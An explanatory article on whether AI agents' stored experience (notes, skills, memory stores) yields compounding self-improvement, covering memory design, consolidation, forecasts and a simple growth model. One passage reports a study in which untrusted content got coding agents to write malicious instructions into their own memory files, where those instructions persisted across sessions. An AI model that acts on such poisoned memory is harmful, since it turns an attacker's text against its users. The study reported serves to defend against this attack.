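# Self-improvement of AI agents through stored experience, and whether the gains compound

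## How an agent stores its experience and learns from it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or searching the web, and using each result to choose the next action. Some agents also keep records of finished work and draw on them in later tasks. An agent's experience repository is the lasting store of these records, which may be logs, notes, skills or structured pages. With a good repository, an agent can repeat what it did before without having to work it out again or have its model retrained. It is still an open question whether the gains merely add up, level off, or make further gains come faster.

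### Why a model starts each task afresh

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and they hold what the model learned from its training data. Anthropic's introductory lesson *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* calls this built-in knowledge "parametric memory." Ordinary use doesn't change the weights (engineers call them "frozen"), so a model retains nothing from a task just by doing it.

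A model also draws its answers from the text in front of it. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines the context window as all the text a model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself. Current flagship Claude models take up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words), or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. An agent that reads files and test output all day can fill even that. The software then asks the model to summarize the session so far and replaces the original text with the summary, a step known as compaction. Compaction lets a session continue but carries nothing over to the next one. In a post that VentureBeat quoted, Anthropic's engineers wrote that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before".

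Anything that lasts must therefore be stored outside the model, and the harness has to store it. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and memory. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes it as the loop that calls the model and passes the model's tool requests to the machines that carry them out. Anthropic keeps the harness separate from the session log, an append-only record of everything that happened, so that the harness can retrieve history that compaction dropped. If the harness saves a note at the end of one task and loads it into the context window at the start of the next, the same frozen model will behave differently the second time. This works because of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up facts and patterns from text in its input without any change to its weights.

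### Two loops, and an invented example

The inner loop is the cycle of acting and observing within one task. The outer loop runs more slowly, across tasks. In it, the agent or its harness reviews finished work, stores something from it, and uses that to change how later work is done. A 2026 Business Standard report on agent records makes the same distinction. An agent that sees one approach fail and tries another has used experience within the task, but it may not have stored anything for later tasks.

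This example and its numbers are invented. A coding agent has to fix a bug in a billing program. The tests fail with a connection error, and the agent spends 40 steps on configuration files and package versions before it finds that the test suite needs a database service running first. All of this work is part of the inner loop. Before it finishes, the agent writes a note with the command that starts the service. A week later, a new session on the same code loads the note, starts the service, checks that it is up and runs the tests, in 5 steps. Measuring the gain requires a reset control, which is the same agent doing the same tasks with its memory wiped before each one. The reset control takes 40 steps again, so the gain is 35 steps.

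Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, puts the arrangement into two equations. At step t the agent receives an input x and chooses an action a:

a(t) = π( x(t), R(M(t), x(t)), g(t) )

M(t+1) = U( M(t), x(t), a(t), o(t), r(t) )

Here π is the model, M the memory, R the operation that reads from it, and g the agent's goals. U is the operation that updates the memory using the environment's feedback o and any reward-like signal r. When M persists after the task ends, the equations describe the outer loop as well as the inner one. The agent's actions determine what enters memory, and the contents of memory shape its later actions, so Du warns that a single bad entry can spoil behaviour for a long time.

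### The outer loop, step by step

Stored experience starts as a trajectory, the record of one attempt at a task. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian et al., 2026) defines a trajectory as the chronological sequence of the agent's observations and actions. Trajectories contain hallucinations, logical errors and approaches that failed. In the billing example, almost all of the 40 steps are false leads, and the one useful fact appears near the end.

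Before the agent can learn from a trajectory, something has to judge whether the attempt succeeded. A coding agent can run tests, but a legal memo has to be judged by a person, another model or the agent itself. Luo and colleagues distinguish reflection based on the model's own knowledge from reflection based on signals from the environment, and regard the second kind as a check on hallucination. That seems right, because a misconception that spoiled the work can easily distort the agent's assessment of it too. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes an intermediate arrangement in which a separate grader, with its own context window, scores the output against a written rubric, so the agent's reasoning can't influence the score. In Anthropic's tests this raised task success by up to 10 points over a standard prompting loop. A wrong verdict does more harm in the outer loop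 than in the inner one, because the agent will use a failed attempt stored as a success as a model for later work.

The agent then draws a lesson from the stored record. In *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026), a component named the Reflector Agent reads the record of a failed attempt, looks for the root cause, such as a wrong date format in a call to another program, and writes a short correction. The correction depends on the diagnosis, and *Learning What to Remember and What to Internalize in LLM Self-Evolution* (2026) points out that a model without the competence to interpret its feedback will produce misleading experience from it. Du describes a worse problem, the self-reinforcing error. An agent that wrongly concludes that a service always fails when given a certain parameter will avoid that call, so it will never collect the evidence that would overturn the conclusion. One remedy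 is to make the agent cite specific episodes for every lesson, for instance three actual failures, although Du concedes that the cited episodes may be unrepresentative.

Before a careful system stores a lesson, according to Du, it rejects entries of little value, puts dates and names into a standard form, merges duplicates, ranks what remains, and tags each entry with its time, source and confidence. Without the tags, an agent that later finds two addresses for one customer can't tell which is current. Stored memory also creates a security risk. *Bad Memory*, a July 2026 study reported by Business Standard, tested the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. It found that it was difficult to use untrusted content to make the agents write malicious instructions into their own memory files, but that once such instructions were there, they could persist and influence later sessions.

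Consolidation means reviewing stored experience between tasks to correct, merge and reorganise it. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, a memory store gathers duplicates, contradictions and stale entries over many sessions because agents make small, local additions to it as they work. Anthropic's remedy, which it calls dreaming, is a separate job that takes from minutes to a few hours. Claude reads the existing store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store that merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and adds patterns found across sessions. The job leaves the old store unchanged, so a person can inspect the new one and decide whether to keep it.

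The name "dreaming" comes from an analogy with the brain that is common in this literature. In *The AI Hippocampus*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2026) compare a model's weights to the neocortex, which learns slowly and holds general knowledge, and external stores to the hippocampus, which records new episodes quickly. The analogy is loose here because dreaming rewrites the external store without changing the weights, so nothing passes into the "neocortex".

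Consolidation can also lose the information it is supposed to preserve. Du calls the gradual form of this loss "summarization drift". Each round of compression drops rare details, so an instruction from the first day, such as "never call the production database directly", may survive one summary and be gone by the third. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that agents free to keep, delete or consolidate their records mostly kept the raw episodes, and did better than agents forced to consolidate. Du considers it almost always wrong to store every interaction verbatim, because noise makes retrieval less precise, but also wants an external archive of raw records behind any running summary. Together, the two sources suggest keeping the raw episodes and storing them separately from the summaries.

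Retrieval usually works by similarity. The system turns each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and returns the entries closest to the current task. But the most similar entries aren't always the most useful. When a user asks "Why did that crash?", the agent needs the crash log from two sessions ago, which may look nothing like the question. Other systems load a fixed file instead of searching. Anthropic's Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the agent's notes to itself, whichever limit comes first, so a vital fact on line 201 is missing when the session starts. Loading more can cause other problems. *REM* (2026) notes that irrelevant text distracts models and that they use long inputs unevenly depending on position. These failures tend to raise no error, and the agent does a somewhat worse job.

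Finally, the agent acts again, and even a correct note in its context window may have no effect. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) counted 55 difficult test episodes in which the retrieved text contained the right value, and the agent acted on it in 30 of them. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) altered agents' stored experience to see whether their behaviour would change, and found that they reliably depend on raw trajectories but often overlook or misread condensed lessons. This is a problem because the point of extracting a lesson is to condense the experience. Anthropic similarly cautions Claude Code users that the model treats notes as context and is not guaranteed to follow them, that it follows short and specific notes more consistently, and that it may choose arbitrarily between two that conflict.

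### What a bad note costs

In the invented example, these failures do different amounts of harm. If the note exists but retrieval misses it, the agent takes 40 steps, the same as the reset control, so the gain is zero. Suppose instead that the team has replaced the old database service with a new one. This is drift, a change in the environment that makes some stored experience false. The agent follows the note, starts the old service, and loses 15 steps by assuming that the service cannot be the problem. It then searches for 40 steps as before, for a total of 55, which is worse than having no memory.

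Let p be the chance that the note reaches the window, and w the chance that it is wrong. The expected number of steps is then

(1 − p) × 40 + p × [ (1 − w) × 5 + w × 55 ]

With p = 0.8 and w = 0.1, this comes to 16 steps, a saving of 24 steps compared with 35 for a perfect memory. Whatever the value of p, the note saves steps on average as long as w is below 0.7. The threshold is this high only because a wrong note in this example wastes just 15 steps. If a wrong note could lead the agent to delete customer records, wrong notes would have to be very rare for the notes to be worth using.

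The note about the database saves 35 steps each time it applies, so its savings are additive, and ten uses save 350 steps. Because the note is useless for any other test suite, it is also an example of memorization, which means getting better at a kind of task the agent has already met. A broader lesson ("on a connection error in tests, check first which services are running") might cut the search from 40 steps to 20 in a program the agent has never seen. That would be generalization, and it would also let the agent find the next useful fact in fewer steps. Compounding needs this kind of effect, in which accumulated experience raises the rate at which the agent gains further useful experience.

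### From logs to linked pages

Repositories differ in how much they refine the experience they store. The least refined is a log, which keeps one nearly complete entry per trajectory. Luo and colleagues call this stage storage and define two more refined stages. Reflection turns a single trajectory into a critique or correction that can stand alone. Experience, in their narrower sense of the word, draws rules from a group of similar trajectories, and the rules must be far shorter than the trajectories they replace. The entries that *REM* stores, for example, are about a hundredth the size of the trajectory.

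Most notes are plain text. Claude Code has one file of instructions that people write and another of notes that the agent writes from corrections and preferences. Anthropic advises users to keep the instruction file for facts that every session needs, such as build commands, and to move any multi-step procedure into a skill. A skill is a stored procedure, in words or code, that an agent can reuse. Claude Code loads a skill only when someone invokes it or the model finds it relevant.

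Storing experience as code has an advantage over storing it as prose, because a broken function will often fail visibly when the agent runs it, while a false sentence can go unnoticed for months. *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) argues that free-text memories grow stale, redundant and inconsistent with one another as they accumulate, and that large collections are hard to audit. Its system instead represents experience as executable code tied to objects in the environment. But code can also go out of date. Du notes that when an outside service changes its interface, every stored way of calling it becomes invalid, and that few systems track versions.

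The most refined stores are structured as database tables, networks of entities and relations, or wiki-style linked pages. The billing test suite might have its own page, with links to the page on the database service and to the logs behind each statement. An agent that opened the page could follow the link to the database service and learn that the team had replaced it, even if the wording of the agent's task didn't resemble the page on the replacement. According to Du, a store searched by similarity can return the most similar entries, while a structured one can also list every failure involving a given service in the past week. However, somebody has to design the structure in advance.

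### The three things a loop can change

A lesson from past work can be stored in the context, the harness or the model, according to *Continual learning for AI agents* (Chase, 2026), a blog post from LangChain, a company that sells tools for building agents. In the billing example, changing the context means adding the note to the text the model receives. Changing the harness means editing the surrounding software to start the database before every test run, whatever the model does. Changing the model means training its weights on the trajectory, in the hope that it will check for missing services without a reminder.

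Sources define "harness" differently, which can mislead a reader who compares papers. Chase puts an agent's notes and configurable skills outside the harness. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) includes instructions, memory and control logic in the harness, so a result about "harness evolution" may concern only better notes.

The same paper gives practical reasons for leaving the weights alone. Builders avoid the cost of retraining, they can improve an agent whose model they reach only through another company's service, and they can read an edit, compare it with the previous version and track the changes. Knowledge in the weights is hard to inspect, hard to delete and expensive to update, and Du says this is why most deployed agents rely more on external stores. Training on new material also tends to make a model worse at what it could do before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.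 Knowledge in the weights does have the advantage that it needs no retrieval and takes up no room in the context window, which are the two points where notes fail.

When to make updates is a separate choice. Chase distinguishes updates the agent makes while it works from updates an offline job makes later, using a batch of recent trajectories. Harness updates usually happen offline. In the Meta-Harness system, for example, an agent attempts many tasks, the system saves the logs as files, and a coding agent reads them and proposes changes to the harness code.

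### From experience replay to the surveys of 2026

Learning from stored experience is older than language models. In the early 1990s, Long-Ji Lin described experience replay for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The program saves what it did in each situation and what followed, then trains on those records repeatedly instead of using each one once. It uses the records only to change its weights and never reads them as text. DeepMind's Atari-playing networks made the technique famous two decades later. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) describes a related practice in research on catastrophic forgetting, where some methods rehearse stored examples from earlier tasks so that new training does not erase what the model learned from them.

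Language models made a second approach possible because they can read their own records. Three systems from 2023 established this approach. In one of them, Reflexion, an agent that fails a task writes an explanation of what went wrong in ordinary language, and the harness puts it at the start of the prompt for the next attempt. Du's survey reports that Reflexion scored 91% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, compared with 80% for GPT-4 without reflection. Because the agent was retrying problems it had already attempted, the result shows learning across attempts at the same task but doesn't test whether that learning transfers to new tasks.

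Voyager played Minecraft and built a library of skills, saving each working routine as runnable JavaScript with a text description. It collected 3.3 times as many unique items as earlier Minecraft agents and reached milestones in the game's technology tree up to 15.3 times faster. These comparisons are with different agents, so they do not isolate the contribution of stored experience the way a reset control would. Still, Voyager is the early system closest to compounding, because it could build new skills from stored ones.

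ExpeL compared successful trajectories with failed ones and extracted rules of thumb from the differences. This shifted learning from single attempts to many attempts together, a step that Luo and colleagues now place at the top of their scale.

The surveys of 2026 describe many designs for each part of the loop but few that handle all of it well. Luo and colleagues find that most agents' memory is still episodic and tied to specific tasks, and that unrestricted growth of a store harms performance as errors spread through it. Du writes that the step from episodes to general knowledge is particularly neglected and usually depends on hand-written rules or periodic summaries, which are fragile and hard to validate. Wen (2026) concludes in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but that existing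 studies have not yet established that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

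## The argument that experience gains value as agents work longer and more independently

Agents that once answered a single question now work for hours or days on one instruction, and some researchers expect stored experience to gain value as a result. Their case for compounding depends on six premises, which they seldom separate:

1. Longer autonomous work yields more experience for each hour of human attention.
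2. That experience holds information missing from the training data.
3. The agent can tell what worked.
4. Lessons carry over to later tasks.
5. Better agents get longer and harder work, which yields better experience.
6. The store grows faster than it goes out of date.

### What accumulation needs, and what compounding needs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent writes one true and useful note each working day, and that every note then saves it five steps a day. After 100 working days, it saves 500 steps a day compared with the reset control. This requires that the work produce experience, that the experience contain information the model lacked, that the agent recognise what worked, and that the lesson apply again. Even then, the gains accumulate but don't compound, because the hundredth note takes as long to produce as the first.

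Gains compound only if later notes take less time to produce than earlier ones, or are worth more. That can happen if better agents get harder work. A company whose agent has mastered billing bugs might ask it to rebuild the payments system, which would teach it things that fixing bugs could not. It can also happen if old lessons help the agent learn new ones, as the broader lesson about connection errors did in the billing example.

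Obsolescence limits both accumulation and compounding. If an agent adds one note a day and 2% of its notes become false each day, the number of true notes stops growing at 50, because the agent then loses one for each one it adds. More experience also can't make up for poor self-assessment, since an agent that misjudges its own work writes more false lessons the longer it works.

### Silver and Sutton's streams of experience

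The best-known version of the argument is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who helped found modern reinforcement learning. They wrote that models have little left to learn from human data in mathematics, coding and science, because developers have already used, or soon will use, most of the sources good enough to improve a strong agent, and because new theorems and technologies aren't in that data. They also argued that an agent soon outgrows any fixed method of generating artificial data, whereas data from its own interactions can get better as the agent does.

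Silver and Sutton want agents to have a "stream" of experience that continues for months or years instead of starting afresh with each task. A health agent connected to a user's wearable devices could follow sleep and activity for months and adjust its advice as long-term trends appeared. Silver and Sutton define reinforcement learning broadly enough to include agents that adapt through their context as well as agents that change their weights, so the argument also applies to repositories of notes.

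Their main example is AlphaProof, the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written over many years, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a formal proving system. The proving system could check each attempt immediately and reliably, and AlphaProof could try the same problem any number of times. So the example supports the argument in the kind of domain where it is easiest to tell what worked. Lawyers and managers can't check their work this quickly and reliably, or retry the same problem without limit.

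For other domains, Silver and Sutton propose "grounded rewards", which come from the environment instead of from an expert's opinion of the agent's plan. An expert who scores plans in advance limits the agent, because it can't discover strategies that the expert undervalues. A health agent could use resting heart rate and sleep duration as rewards, and a language tutor could use exam results. To keep the agent working toward its user's goals, Silver and Sutton suggest a separate neural network that computes a single reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. For the goal "improve my fitness", the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and it would adjust their weights according to how satisfied the user later is.

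*Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog post of August 2026, objects that they give no rule for choosing which observations should count as rewards, settling conflicts between signals, or revising old lessons when later evidence arrives. Long tasks make this gap more serious. If a coding agent's tests pass today and customers complain in three months, there has to be a rule for which signal the agent should learn from, and by then it may have reused the lesson it drew from the passing tests many times.

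### What deployment reveals

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel stresses what a model could learn inside the organisations that use it: what is happening there, what people want from it, and what mistakes it tends to make. Silver and Sutton focus instead on knowledge that nobody has yet. Patel compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to take an internship. By his estimate, running models for users takes 30 to 50% of a lab's compute, and that compute does almost nothing to improve the models.

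The database command in the billing example is knowledge of this sort, and a general training run would be unlikely to include it. The premise about missing information therefore requires only that agents have access to a workplace, not that they make superhuman discoveries.

Patel's other point is about how models acquire skills in training. A domain is verifiable if someone can check the result. He calls it "grindable" if developers can also run many attempts in parallel from the same starting point. Coding is both: a thousand agents can each get an identical copy of a program with a missing feature, and comparing their attempts shows which actions led to success. Buying something on Amazon is easy to verify but hard to grind, because Amazon would detect a thousand bots and block them. Developers can build imitations of Amazon, Slack and Gmail, although Patel says this takes a lot of work.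 Nobody can build an imitation of an election, a court case or a young business that is good enough to train on. Such projects take months or years, and nobody can rerun them with one decision changed.

He concludes that models will have to learn these jobs from scarce, messy, real experience, because the relevant information exists nowhere else. But the same facts weaken another premise, because the jobs where this information is hardest to get any other way are also those where an agent has the most trouble telling which of its actions worked.

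Two months later, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel (2026) argued explicitly that the gains compound. Once deployment becomes part of training, he wrote, the benefits of being ahead grow at an increasing rate, because the best model attracts more users with more complicated work, and their feedback improves it further. This applies the premise about harder work to a whole company instead of a single agent. The argument depends on the company combining what its model learns from different customers. Patel conceded that merging many separately updated copies into one may be harder than updating a copy for one customer, but he expected developers to manage it.

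Customers may not let AI companies train on their data. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, notes that many firms' private data protects them from competitors, and that AI vendors currently win business by promising never to train on it. Forethought still expects firms to make deals. An AI company could pay a firm more for its data than the firm could earn from it, perhaps in the AI company's own shares, or it could train a model that works for that firm alone. In the second case, each firm's experience would still accumulate but would no longer improve the model for everyone, and Forethought accepts that learning would be slower.

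### Plenty of experience, not yet expertise

A large amount of experience has not been enough to make agents expert researchers. In *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a series of posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, Subramani, Arike and colleagues call an agent a continual learner if it receives lasting updates of any kind during deployment. They observe that agents together gather experience of AI research much faster than any individual person. But when they wrote, nothing had made agents as good at carrying out such research from start to finish as capable people become after years of practice.

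The comparison shows that the volume of experience isn't sufficient, but not why. Agents may discard most of their experience, in which case better repositories would help. The experience they gather "together" is a total across separate stores, because instruction files and skills built for one user don't reach other users by default.

The other possibility is that agents can't find the valuable part of what they keep. Subramani and colleagues lend this some support by citing an experienced researcher's advice to juniors to extract far more from each result than whether it succeeded. A harness can prompt an agent to write down predictions, check them later and keep a research log, but getting the agent to identify and absorb the key insight each time remains unsolved. If this is the main obstacle, a larger store would not remove it.

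Subramani and colleagues still think the gains could compound. Improving how agents learn after deployment is itself part of AI research, so agents that got better at research could improve their own learning. They expect this to happen and think it could be an important part of recursive self-improvement.

### Whether long contexts or stronger models make a store unnecessary

People often say that a new employee takes six months to become useful. Patel asks, on behalf of optimists at the labs, why a model couldn't hold those six months in its context window. His own figures make the idea look more plausible than it sounds. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he estimates that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. Six months of eight-hour working days are roughly 1,000 hours, or two million words, which would fill about three of today's million-token windows. An agent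 processes text much faster than a person, so its six months would need more space, but windows have also been growing.

Patel offers several replies. Models tend to perform worse on very long inputs, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him that this can happen when a company trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones. Patel infers that practice on short tasks doesn't fully prepare a model for long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into the remark. He adds that a record can't keep growing forever with every user and task. People compress what they learn, and he thinks this helps them generalize.

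A simpler reply to the long-context objection is that a thousand copies of an agent working in parallel have a thousand separate context windows, so one copy can benefit from another's discovery only if something saves the discovery and passes it on. A context that lasted six months would also be an experience repository itself, one that keeps nearly everything and refines it very little. The objection therefore counts more against changing the weights than against keeping experience.

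*Prosaic Continual Learning* defends roughly this position, arguing that notes and better use of long contexts will achieve a lot. It compares stored memories to the summaries that models write during compaction, and reports that newer models use them more successfully. Progress is uneven, however. When the context included an irrelevant note about apples, Claude ignored it, while the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 always mentioned it.

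Patel doubts that text can pass on skill learned from experience at all. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he imagines a line of students learning the saxophone. Each makes one attempt and writes notes for the next, who has also never played. He thinks no amount of notes would let a later student play well on the first try, because the skill has to build up in the player.

His evidence from office work is less clear-cut. Patel (2025) described writing an essay with a model whose suggestions were bad for the first four paragraphs. He rewrote those paragraphs and showed the model his versions, and its suggestions for the next paragraph were good. The model lost this understanding when the session ended. But it had learned his style from text alone, without any change to its weights, so an agent that saved his rewrites might be able to learn from them again. He also found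 that Claude Code would undo an optimisation they had worked out together, because the compaction summary had left out the reason for it. This is a good argument against relying on summaries, but it doesn't show that a fuller written record would fail.

Stronger base models could also make stored experience less valuable. If a new model checks for missing services without being told, it might fix the billing bug in 8 steps instead of 40, and the note that cuts the work to 5 steps would then save only 3 steps instead of 35. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, commenting under Patel's 2025 essay, argued that on most useful tasks agents were held back by something other than their inability to learn on the job. In software engineering, he said, they were usually just confused or bad at acting as agents. By June 2026 Patel himself was writing that agents could solve more ambitious problems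 over longer periods, which he linked to more training. He also accepted that developers can train models for common office tasks in advance. This training is extremely inefficient by human standards, but a company can spread its cost over billions of sessions.

As models improve, general lessons will lose their value fastest. Even a better model can't infer which database a company switched to last Tuesday, so private and recent facts should keep their value for longer. Whether the total gain from stored experience shrinks depends on how quickly people give better models harder work, where they again have a lot to learn.

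### Long tasks bring few and late verdicts

The premise about human attention is true but can mislead, because longer tasks produce more experience per hour of attention without producing more human feedback. Suppose an engineer spends one hour describing a task and checking the result. If the agent works for 40 hours instead of 2, the record is twenty times as long, but the engineer still gives only one verdict on whether the work was good. If the work failed, the cause could be any of thousands of actions.

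This was one of Patel's reasons in 2025 for doubting that agents would soon be reliable at operating computers. An agent might need to work for two hours before anyone could see whether it had done the job correctly. Some results take far longer to judge, however fast the agent works. Silver and Sutton give the example of a new drug, which needs trials that nobody can complete overnight, and suggest that such delays may naturally slow AI self-improvement.

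Few verdicts would matter less if models learned a lot from each one. Patel estimates that a person has taken in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, whereas developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions, up to around a million times as much. Larger models need less data, so one might hope that size will close the gap. Patel answers with the "Chinchilla" scaling law, a formula for a model's prediction error L given its number of parameters N and its training tokens D:

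L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E, A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to experiments. When compute is split optimally between model size and data, the size term is β/α times the data term, or 0.82 times with the published values of about 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so the data term could rise to 1.82 times its old value without increasing the total error. The model would then need 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5 times, less data. Patel rounds this to ten, which is small compared with a gap of thousands to millions.

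However, the formula describes training from scratch, while a model that reads a note in a repository learns from a single example. Forethought thinks in-context learning is already much more data-efficient than training, despite its weaknesses. Long tasks also produce feedback as the agent works. The billing agent learned about the database from a connection error and a successful test run, and didn't need the engineer's review to do so. The sparse-feedback objection is therefore weaker for software than for management or law.

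Subramani and colleagues hope to supply the missing verdicts by having agents check their own intermediate steps. They point out that different long tasks share parts, such as choosing suitable datasets for a machine-learning project, so an agent can practise a part many times even if it rarely finishes a whole project. But they acknowledge that if nobody can verify an intermediate step, it is also hard to train an agent to verify it. Greenblatt thinks people learn on the job in much the same way, by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting. On this account, current models are worse than people at judging their own work and at learning from each case, but only by degree, and the gap continues to narrow.

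Running many copies of an agent also produces more feedback. A thousand agents, each working on a 40-hour task, produce a thousand final verdicts in a week. But if people have to provide those verdicts, the saving in human attention that the argument started from disappears.

### Progress makes old experience obsolete

The premise that better agents do harder work is in tension with the premise that the store grows faster than it decays, because agents that make faster progress also change their tools and methods faster, so their stored experience goes out of date sooner. Forethought describes a version of this problem in AI research and calls it the "paradigm tax". Models understand the Transformer, the design behind current language models, because they have trained on millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that use it. A technique that an AI invents has no such material. Each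 major invention therefore leaves the AI less competent in its own field until it has produced new material or learned to manage with less.

Forethought replies that a tax of this kind slows progress without stopping it from accelerating. Suppose three successive advances would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months. If the tax makes each take 50% longer, they take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, and each is still faster than the one before. This is correct as long as the tax lengthens every advance by the same proportion. If it instead doubled the time for the second advance and multiplied the time for the third by 2.67, all three would take 18 months and progress would not accelerate. Forethought expects the tax to fall as AI systems get better at learning from small amounts of data, and would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the whole process.

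Notes about one company's systems lose value faster when those systems change often or when someone replaces the model the notes were written for. Silver and Sutton see continued experience as the solution, because an agent that keeps learning can discover that a piece of hardware has broken and work around it, while a fixed system can't detect that its environment has changed. This depends on the agent continuing to test its old beliefs.

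### Forecasts that depend on learning from experience

In June 2025 Patel said he would bet at even odds on 2028 for an AI that could do a small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent general manager could in a week, and on 2032 for an AI that learns on the job "as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human" in any white-collar work. His test was an AI video editor that after six months understood his preferences and his audience as deeply as a human editor would. He thought that if AI progress stopped altogether, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, because models that couldn't build up context couldn't act as real employees. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed with Patel that continual learning is important, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

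Patel expected that once the problem was solved, copies of one model would work throughout the economy and pool what they learned, so that a single AI would in effect be learning every job at once. He called this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" and thought it could happen without any further advance in algorithms. Greenblatt estimated that a human lifetime of thought takes perhaps 3 × 10^23 computing operations, and that companies would soon train models with 10^27, over 3,000 times as many. An AI that learned as much as the best people from the same amount of computing would therefore quickly far surpass them. Greenblatt noted that progress would be slower if such learning needed much more computing per example.

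Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied to Patel that he saw even odds of such learning by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel did. They disagreed mainly about whether on-the-job learning or automated research would come first. Patel thinks the lack of on-the-job learning holds back transformative AI. Kokotajlo expected AI to get past that obstacle by automating research. In his forecast, AI becomes superhuman at coding in early 2028 and speeds up research so much that an innovation otherwise due in 2032 arrives later in 2028.

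Forethought agrees with Kokotajlo on the order of events. It argues that AI researchers inside a data centre could invent an efficient learning algorithm. It also argues that learning algorithms carry over between domains far better than trained networks do. For example, the AlphaZero algorithm learned both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. Forethought guesses that after such an invention, AI would take about a year to learn to automate most work in competitive industries. On this view, gains compound through research, and experience of ordinary jobs matters mainly afterwards.

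*AI 2027* says that "finishes training" has become a misnomer because its fictional company trains continuously, frequently updating its models with additional data. Kokotajlo's reply to Patel summarises the later stages, in which the company adds a round of training every week and eventually every day, with a growing share of the data coming from real work. The method is crude in early 2027, but a more elegant one replaces it by the middle of the year.

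As of December 2026, none of these dates has arrived. *Prosaic Continual Learning* made a more modest forecast, that notes and long contexts would become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. The closest match to the schedule in *AI 2027* is Composer, a commercial coding model from the company Cursor. Subramani and colleagues report that Cursor updates it from customers' use as often as every five hours. In November 2026, Inc. Russia reported that Trajectory, an 18-person start-up that retrains open models on its customers' feedback, had raised $45 million. The blog post *Era of Experience* (2026) reports that Silver has left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes Sutton's new company, Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

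These efforts fit Patel's 2025 prediction that a "broken early version" of continual learning would appear before anything that learns like a person. In August 2026 he still described human-like learning as a future development. Subramani and colleagues knew of no system that both turned records of deployed work into good training examples and protected the model's existing abilities well enough to count as effective.

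Updating a model frequently doesn't by itself make the gains compound. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November experiment in which a model edited its own weights and raised its score on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one.

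## Mathematical models of how returns to experience grow or shrink

An improvement that no later improvement builds on, like each of those weight edits, is a one-off gain. If we plot an agent's gain on its next task against the number of tasks it has finished, a one-off gain appears as a single step up followed by a flat line. Steady accumulation is a straight rising line, because every hundred tasks add as much as the previous hundred. With diminishing returns, each hundred tasks add less than the last, so the curve flattens, either approaching a ceiling or continuing to rise ever more slowly without one.

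When gains compound, accumulated experience raises the rate at which the agent gains more, and the curve bends upward. The curve also bends upward if people start giving the agent tasks that have more to teach, so an upward bend is evidence of compounding only if the stored experience caused it.

A one-off gain can look like steady accumulation, depending on what the vertical axis measures. The billing note saves the same number of steps at every use, so a graph of total steps saved would rise in a straight line. *Learning assessment and depreciation in learning*, a dissertation on industrial learning curves, warns that cumulative averages can also mislead, because a model fitted to them can show statistically significant learning even in random data.

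### A simple model of a stock of lessons

Let K be the number of usable lessons in a repository. A simple equation for how it changes is

dK/dt = aK^φ − δK

The term aK^φ is the rate at which the agent adds lessons, and a is that rate when the store holds a single lesson. The exponent φ measures how much existing lessons help to make new ones. If φ is 0, they don't help. If φ is 0.5, a store four times as large produces new lessons twice as fast, and if φ is 1, it produces them four times as fast. A negative φ means new lessons get harder to find as the store grows. The last term is the rate of loss, where δ is the share of lessons that go out of date per unit of time.

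By the definition above, gains compound whenever φ is greater than 0. The growth lasts only if φ reaches 1, because losses rise in direct proportion to K. The equation is only an illustration. It treats all lessons as equally good and ignores the harm that false ones do, and the numbers that follow are invented.

When φ is below 1, losses eventually catch up with new lessons, and the store levels off at

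K* = (a/δ)^(1/(1 − φ))

If a is one lesson a day and the daily loss is 2%, the plateau is 50 lessons when φ = 0, as in the earlier example, and 2,500 when φ = 0.5. Halving the loss rate doubles the first plateau and quadruples the second, so maintenance is worth more when lessons build on one another.

The store grows to the higher plateau along an S-shaped curve. Starting from one lesson, it grows faster each day for about 67 days, until it holds 625 lessons, and then more slowly each day. Anyone who measured it for only the first two months would see growth accelerating and might predict that it would keep accelerating.

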